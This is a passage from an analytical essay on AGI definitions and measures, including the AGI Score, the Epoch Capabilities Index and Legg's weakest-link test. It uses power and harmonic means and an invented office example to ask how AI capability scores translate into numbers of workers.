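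Users may not notice these bottlenecks, because developers find ways around them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", which use a system's strengths to cover for its weaknesses. One is to put everything a model might need, such as all the code for a program, into its context window, the text it can process at once. The model seems to remember the project because it processes the code again each time. They argue that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention and does not work for tasks that build up context over days or weeks. A real solution might be a component that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience.

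Another workaround is to let the model search the internet or a database before it answers. This reduces invented facts, but it hides the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training and its lack of any lasting memory of its interactions with a user.

A person who wants to know what a model can do by itself should turn these tools off, as most of the memory tests do. But when counting workers, a fair comparison would let the AI use its tools, because employees use notes, search engines and old emails without being marked down for it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system with any tools built into it. They admit that this can spoil a test, since a model that looks up a historical event doesn't show that it remembers it. At a minimum, they want the people in the comparison to get the same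 tools.

For an office copy, then, a zero for storage matters only if notes and long context windows can't make up for it. They may well be enough for drafting and coding that finish within a day, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to fail on projects that run for weeks.

### The score does not measure a share of a job

GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that it is worth 57% of a worker or can do 57% of jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", leaves out specialised know-how with economic value and does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

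A model can gain 2 points on the averaged score by learning to keep a musical beat and tell which of two notes is higher, but this would not make it more useful to an accounting firm. Learning the tax code would help the firm a great deal but add nothing to the score. Narrow technology can also make a lot of money. Hendrycks and colleagues give the iPhone as a reason not to define AGI by profit, since it has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent.

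This definition is therefore not an occupation-level one, and the two kinds can disagree about the same system. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorts definitions of AGI into families and places this one in a psychometric family, based on mental testing, separate from the economic ones. He then uses sources from 2024 and 2025 to check whether each family supports the claim that current AI is AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the psychometric definition and could not be settled under the economic ones without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did the scoring, but the disagreement between families does not depend on fine judgements, since GPT-5 was 43 points short of the psychometric standard.

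Burnell and colleagues expect mental abilities to matter for jobs. For example, a system that cannot plan would probably struggle with long tasks with many steps. But nobody has measured how strong these links are, so an AGI Score can't be converted into a number of workers.

### Objections to the weights and the tests

Reynolds objects to the equal weights. He argues that speed and memory storage should not count the same, because a slow system can still learn and reason, while one that retains nothing can never build on its experience. He suggests starting from the evidence on people and giving more weight to abilities that correlate closely with general intelligence. His illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for the two kinds of long-term memory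 and 6% for speed.

Applied to the profiles in the table, these weights raise GPT-5 from 57% to about 64% and GPT-4 from 27% to about 30%. They also make the problem Reynolds complains of slightly worse. Long-term storage now counts for 7% instead of 10%, so a system with no lasting memory could score 93%. Reynolds offers the weights only as a starting point. His other proposal, which deals with memory much better, is to add separate measures of whether abilities last, including one of how much a system retains between sessions without outside help.

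Hendrycks and colleagues weight every ability equally because they are uncertain which matter most, though they accept that other schemes could be reasonable. Tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict how well a person will do on other mental tests, but they may not do so for an AI. This is a good argument against using human weights, but it does not show that equal weights are right. The choice of weights affects the measure of progress but not whether a system counts as AGI, because a system with full marks on every ability scores 100% under any weights.

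A deeper objection is that a puzzle that measures reasoning in people may measure something else in an AI. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when the puzzles were given as text instead of images. An engineer found that enlarging the puzzles in an ARC test, without changing their logic, made models do much worse. In both cases the models seem to have had trouble seeing the puzzle, and a grader who looked only at the scores would have blamed their reasoning. Giving the test as both text and images, as the definition does for induction, makes this kind of error easier to detect, but it does not show whether the other tests measure the same thing in machines as in people.

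The comparison with people is also less exact than a percentage suggests. Burnell and colleagues say that earlier frameworks, including this one, do not cover the full range of human cognition and lack "robust comparisons to human performance". They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This would produce a profile showing what percentage of these people a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, with no overall score. Their list overlaps with the CHC one but adds attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). Testing such a sample would define the human baseline much more precisely, but evaluators would still have to combine results from the tasks within each faculty, so some averaging would remain. The profiles in their paper are of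 hypothetical systems.

### An index with no ceiling

The Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166, also gives each model a single score, but it has no human standard and no upper limit. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks that go into the index. A plain average of them would be misleading because few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, and a model tested only on easy ones would rank higher.

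Epoch AI's solution comes from item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares it to chess ratings. Each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale, much as both players and chess puzzles can have ratings. Each benchmark also has a slope, which describes how quickly scores on it rise as models improve. In the usual form of such a model, the expected score is:

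expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results at once.

Suppose that model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88%. With a slope of 1, B is 2 units more capable than A. On a hard benchmark, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is 2 units above B. C must then be 4 units above A, even though A and C were never tested on the same benchmark. This chaining lets Epoch AI compare models released years apart, even after the older benchmarks have become too easy to separate the newer models.

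The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which does not make GPT-5 15% more capable. It puts the original GPT-4 at 125.8, with an uncertainty range from about 115 to 133. An open-ended scale is well suited to measuring the pace of progress, because a score with a ceiling would eventually stop registering improvement. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two. But no score on the index corresponds to one person, so the 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra cannot be converted into a number of workers.

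The index also lets a model's strengths make up for its weaknesses. The weights are implicit and depend on which benchmarks the index includes and how sharply each one separates the models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* argues that a single difficulty scale fails when some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI. It adds human results and replaces the single measure of capability with four, so a model can be ahead of people on one axis and behind on another.

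Because the index measures a single capability with no ceiling, a model's score can keep rising as its mathematics improves, even if a weakness elsewhere remains. The AGI Score caps the marks for mathematics, and GPT-5 already had full marks, so the total can rise further only through the abilities that GPT-5 lacked.

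## What follows from requiring human level on every task?

Under a weakest-link rule, better mathematics can't make up for a weakness elsewhere, because the worst skill alone decides the result. The rule has two forms. If x₁ to xₙ are an AI's levels on n tasks, and 1 is the reference human's level on each, then:

lowest-score form: rating = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

pass-all form: human-level if every x is at least 1, and otherwise not

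The same systems count as human-level under the lowest-score form and the pass-all form, since every score reaches 1 exactly when the lowest one does. The two forms differ on systems that fall short. The invented office worker does the weeks-long project at 0.1 times human speed, so one copy counts as a tenth of a worker under the lowest-score form and as no worker under the pass-all form. Requiring 100% on the AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues makes it a pass-all test.

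If a system's rating is its lowest score, improving any skill other than the weakest does not raise it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for storing long-term memories, so both are rated 0, even though GPT-5's average score was more than double GPT-4's. For this reason, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* calls the minimum "often too sparse to be practical". The rule's best-known supporters mainly use it to decide whether a system counts as AGI, and for that purpose it does not need to measure partial progress.

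### Legg, Chollet and Hassabis

Shane Legg, a Google DeepMind co-founder who helped coin the term AGI, holds the strictest version of this requirement. In Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He would test for it in two phases. In the first, the AI attempts perhaps thousands of tasks on which testers know how people typically perform, and "if it fails at any of those tasks, it fails to meet my definition". In the second, a team gets a month or two to look for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't, and may examine the inside of the system. If the team finds one, the AI fails.

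Legg had described much the same test in 2023, in Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He admitted that nobody will ever have a complete list of what people can do. The machine might always fall short on some task, but if people can't find one with some effort, he would call the system an AGI for all practical purposes.

Legg has also used softer wording. Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, quotes a social media post in which Legg asks for better than typical human performance on "virtually all" cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus objects that this subtle redefinition moves the goalposts a long way. The word "virtually" matters because it allows some failures, so a system with one serious gap could qualify.

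In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, says people will know that AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored up to 87.5% on a partly private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, well above the human average of 64.2% that Morris and colleagues use. Chollet still did not consider it AGI, because it failed some very easy tasks. It failed to solve about 34 of the 400 public puzzles even with a very large amount of computing power.

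Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on the next set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), the version that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only 3%. It was a different model from the preview that had scored 87.5%, so the fall exaggerates how much one system lost. But the puzzle designers, who had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, had still produced tasks that people could do and a leading model could not. GPT-6 Astra has since scored as high as 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it. By Chollet's test, that result matters less than whether anyone can still design another set of tasks that people can do and leading models cannot.

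In a January 2025 interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, described current models as very strong in some things and surprisingly weak in others. That August, he said that it should not be "that easy for the average person to just find a trivial flaw", according to The Hans India's *Google DeepMind CEO*. In December, he contrasted models' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad with their trivial mistakes in logic and poor chess. He expects an AGI to be "consistent across the board", according to Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*.

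Consistency alone is a weaker requirement than Legg's, since a system slightly worse than people at everything would be perfectly consistent. Hassabis presumably wants a high level as well. His August remark also calls for a less thorough search for failures than Legg's. A system might pass an afternoon of testing by an average person and still fail two months of testing by a team of specialists who can inspect it.

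In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. Legg disagreed, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the Financial Times. He kept to his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He also doubted that Astra met OpenAI's own definition, which requires an AI to do most economically valuable cognitive work, so the disagreement is about more than how strict the rule should be.

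That week Legg, Hassabis and Google's James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute. Under its definition, an AGI must have every mental ability that the human brain has. Constantin reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026) that they think current systems still fail at some basic tasks but that developers will soon close the gaps. The three directors also think the technology lacks consistency and creativity, according to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026). Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) that Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years.

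### Why one missing skill can matter so much

The case for the rule is that a single missing skill can stop a worker from working alone. Legg's example is learning on the job. Employers expect new staff to learn the work over time, not to know everything on the first day. In December 2025 he considered AI systems poor at this kind of learning, even though they spoke some 150 languages and knew about the small New Zealand town where he grew up. A copy of such a system needs somebody to brief it repeatedly.

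In the invented office, a person would have to step in to keep the project on course. The worker would then be the copy and the person together, so a forecaster who counted the copy as a full worker would leave out the person's labour. This is a serious error if the forecast concerns what AI could do without people. Adding copies doesn't help much, because copies of the same model tend to have the same gaps.

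The search for failures also makes the test harder to game, because developers can't train a model on a task that nobody has invented yet. Legg points out that a system built to do any particular set of tasks might still fail at things almost anybody can do. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI-1, so part of its score may have come from practice.

Legg also favors looking at each skill separately for safety reasons. A system can be far better than people in one area and fragile in another, and he thinks society will misjudge both the opportunities and the risks unless it knows which areas are which. This is a good reason to publish the whole skill profile, but a weaker reason to report only the lowest score, which hides a system's strengths as thoroughly as an average hides its weaknesses.

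### Most people would fail

Suppose the test requires an above-median score on each of ten abilities. A person has a 1 in 2 chance of being above the median on any one of them. If the abilities are unrelated, the chance of being above it on all ten is:

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1 in 1,024

Human abilities do tend to go together, which makes all-round success more common. To see how much more common, suppose that each pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. A simple way to build such abilities is to give each person eleven independent random draws from the same bell curve. Ten of them, z₁ to z₁₀, belong to the separate abilities, and the person's abilities all share the other one, z₀:

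ability i = zᵢ − z₀

Half of the variation in each ability comes from its own draw and half from the shared one, so any two abilities correlate at 0.5. The median of each ability is 0, because zᵢ is as likely to be above z₀ as below it. A person is therefore above the median on all ten abilities only if z₀ is smaller than each of the other ten draws. All eleven draws come from the same curve, so each is equally likely to be the smallest, and the chance of being above the median on all ten abilities is 1 in 11.

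So even with fairly strong correlations, about 91% of people would fall below the median on at least one task. Allowing one failure, which is one way to read Legg's "virtually all", doubles the chance of passing to 2 in 11, because the person then passes if z₀ is either the smallest or the second smallest of the eleven draws.

Legg doesn't want to set the bar much above what people can typically do, because many people would then fail a test of general intelligence that they ought to pass. But if the list of tasks is long, each task has to be very easy. With ten unrelated tasks, half of all people would pass the whole test only if 93% of people could do each task. With a thousand, the figure is 99.93%. If performance on the tasks is correlated, they could be somewhat harder, but a task that only most people can do would still be too hard for a list of that length.

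Real results show the same effect. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* gives "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI" as the principle behind its puzzles, and each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts. But the average person scored only 60%, according to the 2025 post on o3's result, or 66%, according to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. *AI's Achilles Heel* adds that the pooled answers of five to ten people will include a correct one for every puzzle. Simple arithmetic suggests the same. If each person misses a random 34% of the puzzles, the chance that five people all miss a given puzzle is 0.34⁵, or less than half a percent.

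A perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore the standard of a small group. Chollet's article uses two different human standards. His test for AGI refers to "regular humans", but when he predicted that o3 would do poorly on the new puzzles, he compared it with a smart human, who he thought would score over 95% without training. The average person scored much lower.

A supporter of the rule could reply that it was never meant to be applied to people. Legg wants to know when an AI stops failing in ways that would be surprising in a person, and a puzzle that a third of people miss wouldn't test for that. This reply is reasonable for deciding whether a machine belongs in the same category as human minds, but it doesn't work for counting workers, because a standard that most employees would fail doesn't describe one worker.

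There is still some reason to be stricter with copies than with people. Ten employees with different weaknesses may have no gaps as a team, while ten copies of one model are much less likely to cover for each other. But this argument is about teams, so a fair test would compare a team of copies, perhaps of several different models, with a team of people.

### Longer lists and noisy tests

The lowest score also depends on how finely the tester divides the work. A broad task's score is some kind of average of the scores for its parts, and the worst part can't score above that average. Splitting a task therefore can't raise the minimum, but it can lower it.

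The weeks-long project takes the person in the invented office four hours a week and would take the copy 40. Suppose the person spends two of those hours updating the schedule and two following up promises that colleagues made weeks ago, while the copy needs 10 hours for the schedule and 30 for the promises. If the two parts count as separate tasks, the copy's speeds are 0.2 and about 0.07, so its rating drops from 0.1 to about 0.07, although it does the same work in the same time. Similarly, an AI would almost certainly rate lower on ESCO's 14,000 skills than on O*NET's much shorter list of work activities.

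Legg's second phase has no fixed list of tasks, so the result depends on how hard the team looks. A team with two months will find at least as many failures as it would in one. People would do badly on this test too. A determined team that spent two months testing one office worker could probably find something that most people can do and this person can't, such as recognising faces or reading a map.

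Errors of measurement push the lowest score down as well. Suppose that an AI has the same true score on ten tasks, and that each test result is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. Some results will be too high and others too low, and the minimum always picks the one with the worst luck. For ten draws from a bell curve, the smallest is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the middle:

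1.54 × 5 = 7.7 points too low

The average of the ten results has no such bias, because high and low errors tend to cancel out. The bias is even stronger in the pass-all form than in the lowest-score form. An AI with a true level 5 points above the bar on all ten tasks would have an 84% chance of passing each test, but only an 18% chance of passing all ten.

The table shows how these effects grow with the number of tasks.

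| Tasks on the list | People above the median on all, if tasks are unrelated | People above the median on all, if each pair correlates at 0.5 | Average error in the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 5 | 5.1 points too low |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 | 7.7 points too low |
| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 101 | 12.5 points too low |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10³⁰¹ | 1 in 1,001 | 16.2 points too low |

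The bias is largest when the true scores are close together. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage was so far below most of its other scores that luck hardly affected which ability came last. But a system that is about to qualify as human-level may have many scores just above the bar, and then noise can easily change whether it passes. Testers can reduce the bias by repeating each test. The average of four runs has half the error of one, which cuts the bias for ten tasks to about 3.8 points. A team that searches for failures should likewise check that a failure happens again before counting it.

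### Far above people by the time it passes

AI reaches human level on different tasks at different times. A system that has just reached human level on its weakest task will therefore be well above it on most others, so calling that system human-level understates what it can do.

A rough calculation shows how far above the human average a system's mean ability would be when its weakest ability reached that average. Morris and colleagues measured the spread of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results as 1.5 human standard deviations. If a system's ten abilities varied by that amount along a bell curve, the weakest would be on average 2.3 standard deviations (1.54 × 1.5) below the mean. When the weakest reached the human average, the mean would therefore be higher than about 99% of people. With Gemini 3 Pro's smaller spread of 0.91, it would be higher than about 92%. Both spreads come from only two tests,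 so these percentages are only illustrative.

The same thing happens in the invented office. Suppose the copy learned to run the project at the person's speed and improved at nothing else. It would spend 1.6 hours on drafting and analysis, 2.4 on coding, 8 on checking and 4 on the project. It would finish 40 hours of human work in 16 hours, so in a normal working week it would do the work of 2.5 people. Under the lowest-score form, it would count as exactly one worker.

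Legg expects real systems to develop in this way, with AI reaching professional level and beyond in areas such as coding and mathematics while developers fix its remaining weaknesses. By his own account, the first system to pass his test would therefore be much more capable than a typical person in several valuable fields. This is in tension with his remark that minimal AGI need not revolutionise the world, because a typical person is no Mozart or Einstein.

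Some AI safety researchers conclude that "human-level AI" is a poor category. They expect weak systems to combine skills below and above the human range, and strong systems to be outside it on almost every skill. Their usual example is Go, where programs took about a year to go from losing to every professional to beating the best ones. If other skills follow that pattern, AI will be near human level on each one only briefly, and no system will be near it on all of them at once.

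Other researchers reply that Go is unusual. In chess, mathematics, writing and programming, AI took years to get from basic competence to the level of the best people, and in some of these fields it has been useful to professionals for much of that time. They think AI could stay roughly as good as people at broad kinds of work, such as software engineering, for several years. People could then study those systems and use them in safety research before anyone built much stronger ones.

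The two sides disagree about the speed of progress and also use different definitions. Under a weakest-link rule, a system counts as below human level until its last gap closes. By then it is far above people in most respects, so the label "human-level" is accurate for hardly any time. AI can meet a looser standard, such as doing about as well as professionals across most of a field, for years. Legg's scale has a different long period, between "minimal AGI" and "full AGI". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he expects it to last three to six years. Full AGI would match even the most exceptional human achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies.

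### A limited list and a stated person

A tester can apply the rule once they state the task list, the reference human, and the conditions of access and effort. Aguilera Briones finds that phrases like "better than the average human" leave these three things implicit. All three affect a verdict based on the weakest task more than they affect an average, because one badly chosen task can decide the result.

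The tester has to write down a limited list of tasks before the test starts. Otherwise anyone can overturn a pass by dividing tasks further or searching for another month until they find one the AI fails. The list should also leave out skills the work doesn't need. An accounting firm has no reason to reject a copy for failing to judge which of two cars in a photograph is bigger, one of the weaknesses Legg cited in 2025.

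The reference human should be a person who could exist. A standard that requires the typical result on every task describes someone with no weaknesses, and very few people are like that. A tester can avoid this by giving the whole list of tasks to a group of real people and setting the bar so that most of those who do the job well would pass.

Test conditions matter because spending more on running an AI often improves its result. The o3 preview scored 87.5% by making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, at an estimated list price of $4,560 a puzzle, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. With six attempts, it scored 75.7% at $26 a puzzle. A rule that ignores cost should use the more expensive result, but an employer would have little use for an AI worker that passed at that price.

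For the invented office, the list could be the four weekly tasks, with several trials of each. The bar could be the slowest work the employer accepts from people already in the job, with the same tools and at a similar cost. The copy would pass on drafting and coding, and probably on checking facts. It would fail on the project unless the employer accepted work at a tenth of normal speed. Whether that failure should disqualify it from the whole job depends on whether the project is a gate task, one that nobody can work around by adding time or copies.

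## Which way of combining skills fits how work is done?

The ordinary average and the lowest score belong to one family of formulas, the power means, which also contains many rules between the two. Suppose a copy works at speeds x₁ to xₙ relative to the reference human on n tasks, and each task has a weight w, with weights that add up to 1. The power mean with exponent p is:

Mₚ = (w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + … + wₙxₙ^p)^(1/p)

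The exponent controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average. It has no value at exactly p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the speeds together:

geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean:

harmonic mean = 1 ÷ (w₁/x₁ + w₂/x₂ + … + wₙ/xₙ)

As p falls further, the result approaches the minimum because negative exponents turn small numbers into large ones. With p = −1, a speed of 0.1 becomes 10 and a speed of 10 becomes 0.1, so the slowest task makes up most of the sum.

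The table applies these rules to the invented office worker, with the person's hours as the weights.

| Rule | Exponent | Workers per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | 5.71 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 3.23 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.77 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.10 |

At an exponent of about −0.8, the copy would count as one worker. A forecaster could get almost any answer by changing the exponent, so the choice needs a reason. For counting workers, it is better to base that choice on how the work gets done than on a view of what general intelligence requires, which is where some researchers start.

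### Averaging over the exponents

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati avoids picking a single exponent by averaging the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1:

score = ½ × ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Fourati applies this stricter score to the ten ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5, weighting each ability equally. GPT-5 falls from 58% under the ordinary average to 24%, and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%. The argument for the stricter score is that general intelligence requires enough competence in every essential ability, because abilities depend on one another. In people, for example, poor working memory can hold back reasoning and learning.

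Hendrycks and colleagues originally reported a total of 57% for GPT-5. Fourati's figure is one point higher, which makes little difference to the results. The extra point must come from working memory, since the other nine abilities add up to 53.

GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories makes much more difference. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other nine scores are, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a tiny floor, which could represent the smallest competence a test can detect. The published geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16%, which corresponds to a floor of 0.0001%. The paper states the floor as 10⁻⁶, but its formula uses scores from 0 to 100. On that scale, 10⁻⁶ is a hundred times lower than 0.0001% and would give a mean of about 10%.

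No realistic memory test could distinguish a true score of 0.0001% from one of 0.1%, but the choice of floor changes the result a great deal. The table shows both measures recalculated from the same ten scores.

| Floor in place of GPT-5's zero | Geometric mean | Average over exponents from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 22% |
| 0.0001% | 16% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 29% |
| 1% | 39% | 36% |

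Averaging over the exponents makes the result less sensitive to the floor, but a floor of 1% still raises the score by half. Fourati also simulates a future model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average is 3 points higher than GPT-5's, while its geometric mean is about 55%, compared with 16% for GPT-5. More than half of that increase comes from the first percentage point of memory storage.

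Profiles without zeros are much less of a problem. Fourati also tries the method on 17 benchmarks, where Gemini 3 Pro's lowest score is 23.4%. The method gives the model 67%, not far below its ordinary average of about 72%.

Like the minimum, the geometric mean depends on how finely the tester divides the list of skills. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is an average over five narrower skills, and the model scored zero on one of them. Fourati finds that a geometric mean lowers the 70% to 19% with the original weights and to 5% with equal weights. Both results depend on the same tiny floor used in place of the zero.

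Fourati supports the 24% by pointing out that GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version, which is much closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is also close to the 6% it scored on a difficult set of reasoning questions. This is weak evidence, because a share of puzzles solved and a share of human ability are not in the same units. A new model could solve far more puzzles without gaining any lasting memory. Even if it solved every puzzle and had full marks on the other nine abilities, it would score only about 38% on Fourati's measure, compared with an ordinary average of 90%.

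The measure is useful as a warning that a high average hides a serious gap. But it isn't based on how much work a system finishes, so GPT-5's score of 24% does not mean that it is worth about a quarter of a person.

### Other weights and repeated tests

A tester can also keep the ordinary average and change what goes into it. In the 2025 paper that proposed unequal weights for the ten abilities, Reynolds builds each weight from two parts:

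weight = λ × (link with general intelligence in people) + (1 − λ) × (importance to other abilities)

The first part comes from human test results and the second from judgement about which abilities others rely on. Reynolds suggests varying λ between 0.6 and 0.9 and publishing the resulting range of scores next to the equal-weight score. A large gap between that range and the equal-weight score would show that the profile is uneven in a way that matters. Developers could later replace these human-based weights with ones measured by weakening one ability in an AI system and seeing how much the others decline.

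His second complaint is about testing a system only once. Suppose a model scores 70% on reasoning problems, then 30% on similar ones a day later in a new session. A report that gave only the first result would be misleading. Reynolds proposes three measures of stability, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Profile stability compares a system's ability scores before and after a change, such as a delay or the loss of a tool. If r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, the measure is (1 + r) ÷ 2. A system that lost half its score on every ability would still get 1, so Reynolds reports the change in the average score as well.
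- Durable learning is the share of newly taught material that the system still knows after one day, three days and a week, in new sessions without outside help.
- Error decay measures how much a system reduces its mistakes over about five attempts with feedback, with a penalty for attempts that make things worse.

He combines the skills with a geometric mean because he thinks strength in one can only partly make up for weakness in another. A system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would get 0.55, compared with 0.67 under the ordinary average.

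The durable learning test would be especially helpful for the invented office, since it comes close to measuring whether a copy that hears about a project on Monday still knows about it a week later. Reynolds would also score systems with their tools partly disabled, which could help an employer judge what would happen if a database failed. Reynolds has not yet calibrated the measures on real systems, so no score has been established for when an AI is stable enough for a job.

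### When weakness means slowness

For some kinds of work, the right exponent follows from arithmetic. Suppose a copy does a whole job alone, with the same mix of tasks as the person, and its only weakness is that it does some of them slowly. The person works 40 hours a week and spends a share w of them on each task. A copy that works at x times the person's speed needs 40w ÷ x hours for the same task, so for the whole job:

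copy's time = 40 × (w₁/x₁ + w₂/x₂ + … + wₙ/xₙ)

The copy's output relative to the person's is the person's time divided by the copy's time:

40 ÷ copy's time = 1 ÷ (w₁/x₁ + w₂/x₂ + … + wₙ/xₙ)

This is the harmonic mean, weighted by the person's hours. The copy in the invented office needs 1.6 hours for analysis and drafting, 2.4 for coding, 8 for checking facts and 40 for the project. The copy therefore takes 52 hours to do what the person does in 40, so it is worth 40 ÷ 52, or 0.77, of a worker. The project takes a tenth of the person's time but more than three-quarters of the copy's.

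Computer engineers had the same problem in describing a machine's speed with one number. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) compares three computers on two programs that each require 100 million calculations. The first computer takes 1 second for one program and 1,000 seconds for the other. The second takes 10 and 100 seconds, and the third takes 20 seconds for each. The third therefore finishes the two programs together 25 times faster than the first. But the first has an ordinary average speed ten times higher than the third, because it is so fast on one program. The first two computers have the same geometric mean speed, although one needs 1,001 seconds in total and the other 110. Only the harmonic mean of the speeds agrees with the total time.

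Smith concludes that engineers should use the harmonic mean for speeds and the ordinary average for times. The University of Washington's *Comparing and summarizing benchmark performance* teaches students the same rule. Some engineers had preferred the geometric mean because it ranks computers in the same order whichever machine they use as the baseline. Smith accepts that it is consistent but says it is still wrong.

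He also connects the harmonic mean with Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part takes. If the office copy could draft and code instantly, it would still need 48 hours for the rest, so its value would rise only from 0.77 to 0.83 of a worker. Doubling its speed on the project, from 0.1 to 0.2, would raise its value to 1.25 workers.

This calculation has to weight tasks by hours, because a task can be important without taking much time. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, asked employees which activities mattered most in their jobs and how long they spent on them. In the 410 responses the team kept, computer use took the most time, at 15.7 hours a week, but was only moderately important. Checking was among the most important activities and took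 10.2 hours. Weighting tasks by importance would give the wrong total time, and therefore the wrong number of workers.

### When the average or the minimum is right

For the same office, the ordinary average measures how much human work the copy would produce if it divided its 40 hours as the person does, with 16 on analysis and drafting, 12 on coding, 8 on checking and 4 on the project. It would produce drafts that would take a person 160 hours, code that would take 60, checks that would take 8 and project work that would take 0.4. The total is 228.4 hours of human work, or 5.71 times the person's week.

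That total is correct, but the office gets ten times as many drafts as before and hardly any project management. The average therefore suits an employer who can use or sell every extra draft and doesn't need the tasks in fixed proportions. A translation agency with a long queue of separate documents might be one such employer. An office that needs one set of drafts for each project would throw most of the extras away.

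If the office needs the four tasks in fixed proportions and the copy can't change its timetable, the minimum is the right rule. The copy does only a tenth of the project work needed, so it completes a tenth of a job however many drafts it produces. A large firm could make the same mistake by assigning 40% of its copies to drafting, 30% to coding, 20% to checking and 10% to projects, to match its human departments. It could produce much more by putting about 77% of them on projects, 15% on checking, 5% on coding and 3% on drafting. The four departments would then produce work in the proportions needed, and output would rise to the harmonic mean.

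### Handing tasks to whoever does them best

A copy's strengths count for more if it doesn't have to do the whole job. Suppose people keep the project and copies do the other three tasks. Those tasks take a person 36 hours and a copy 12, so each copy does the work of three people on that part of the job.

A million copies working 40 hours a week could do these tasks for 3.33 million jobs. The projects in those jobs would take 13.3 million hours a week, so the firm would still need about 333,000 people working full time to do them, 3 million fewer than before. This calculation leaves out the time people and copies spend briefing each other, which could be considerable if the person running the project has to read everything the copy wrote.

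The project could also go to a different AI model. Suppose a second model works at human speed on all four tasks, so one copy of it is worth one worker. If it takes over the project and the first model does the rest, each job needs 12 hours from the first model and 4 from the second. Together they do 40 hours of human work in 16 hours of model time, so each copy is worth 2.5 workers on average, though neither model alone is worth more than one. A forecaster who valued each model separately and added the results would miss this gain.

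### When weakness is a limit on quality

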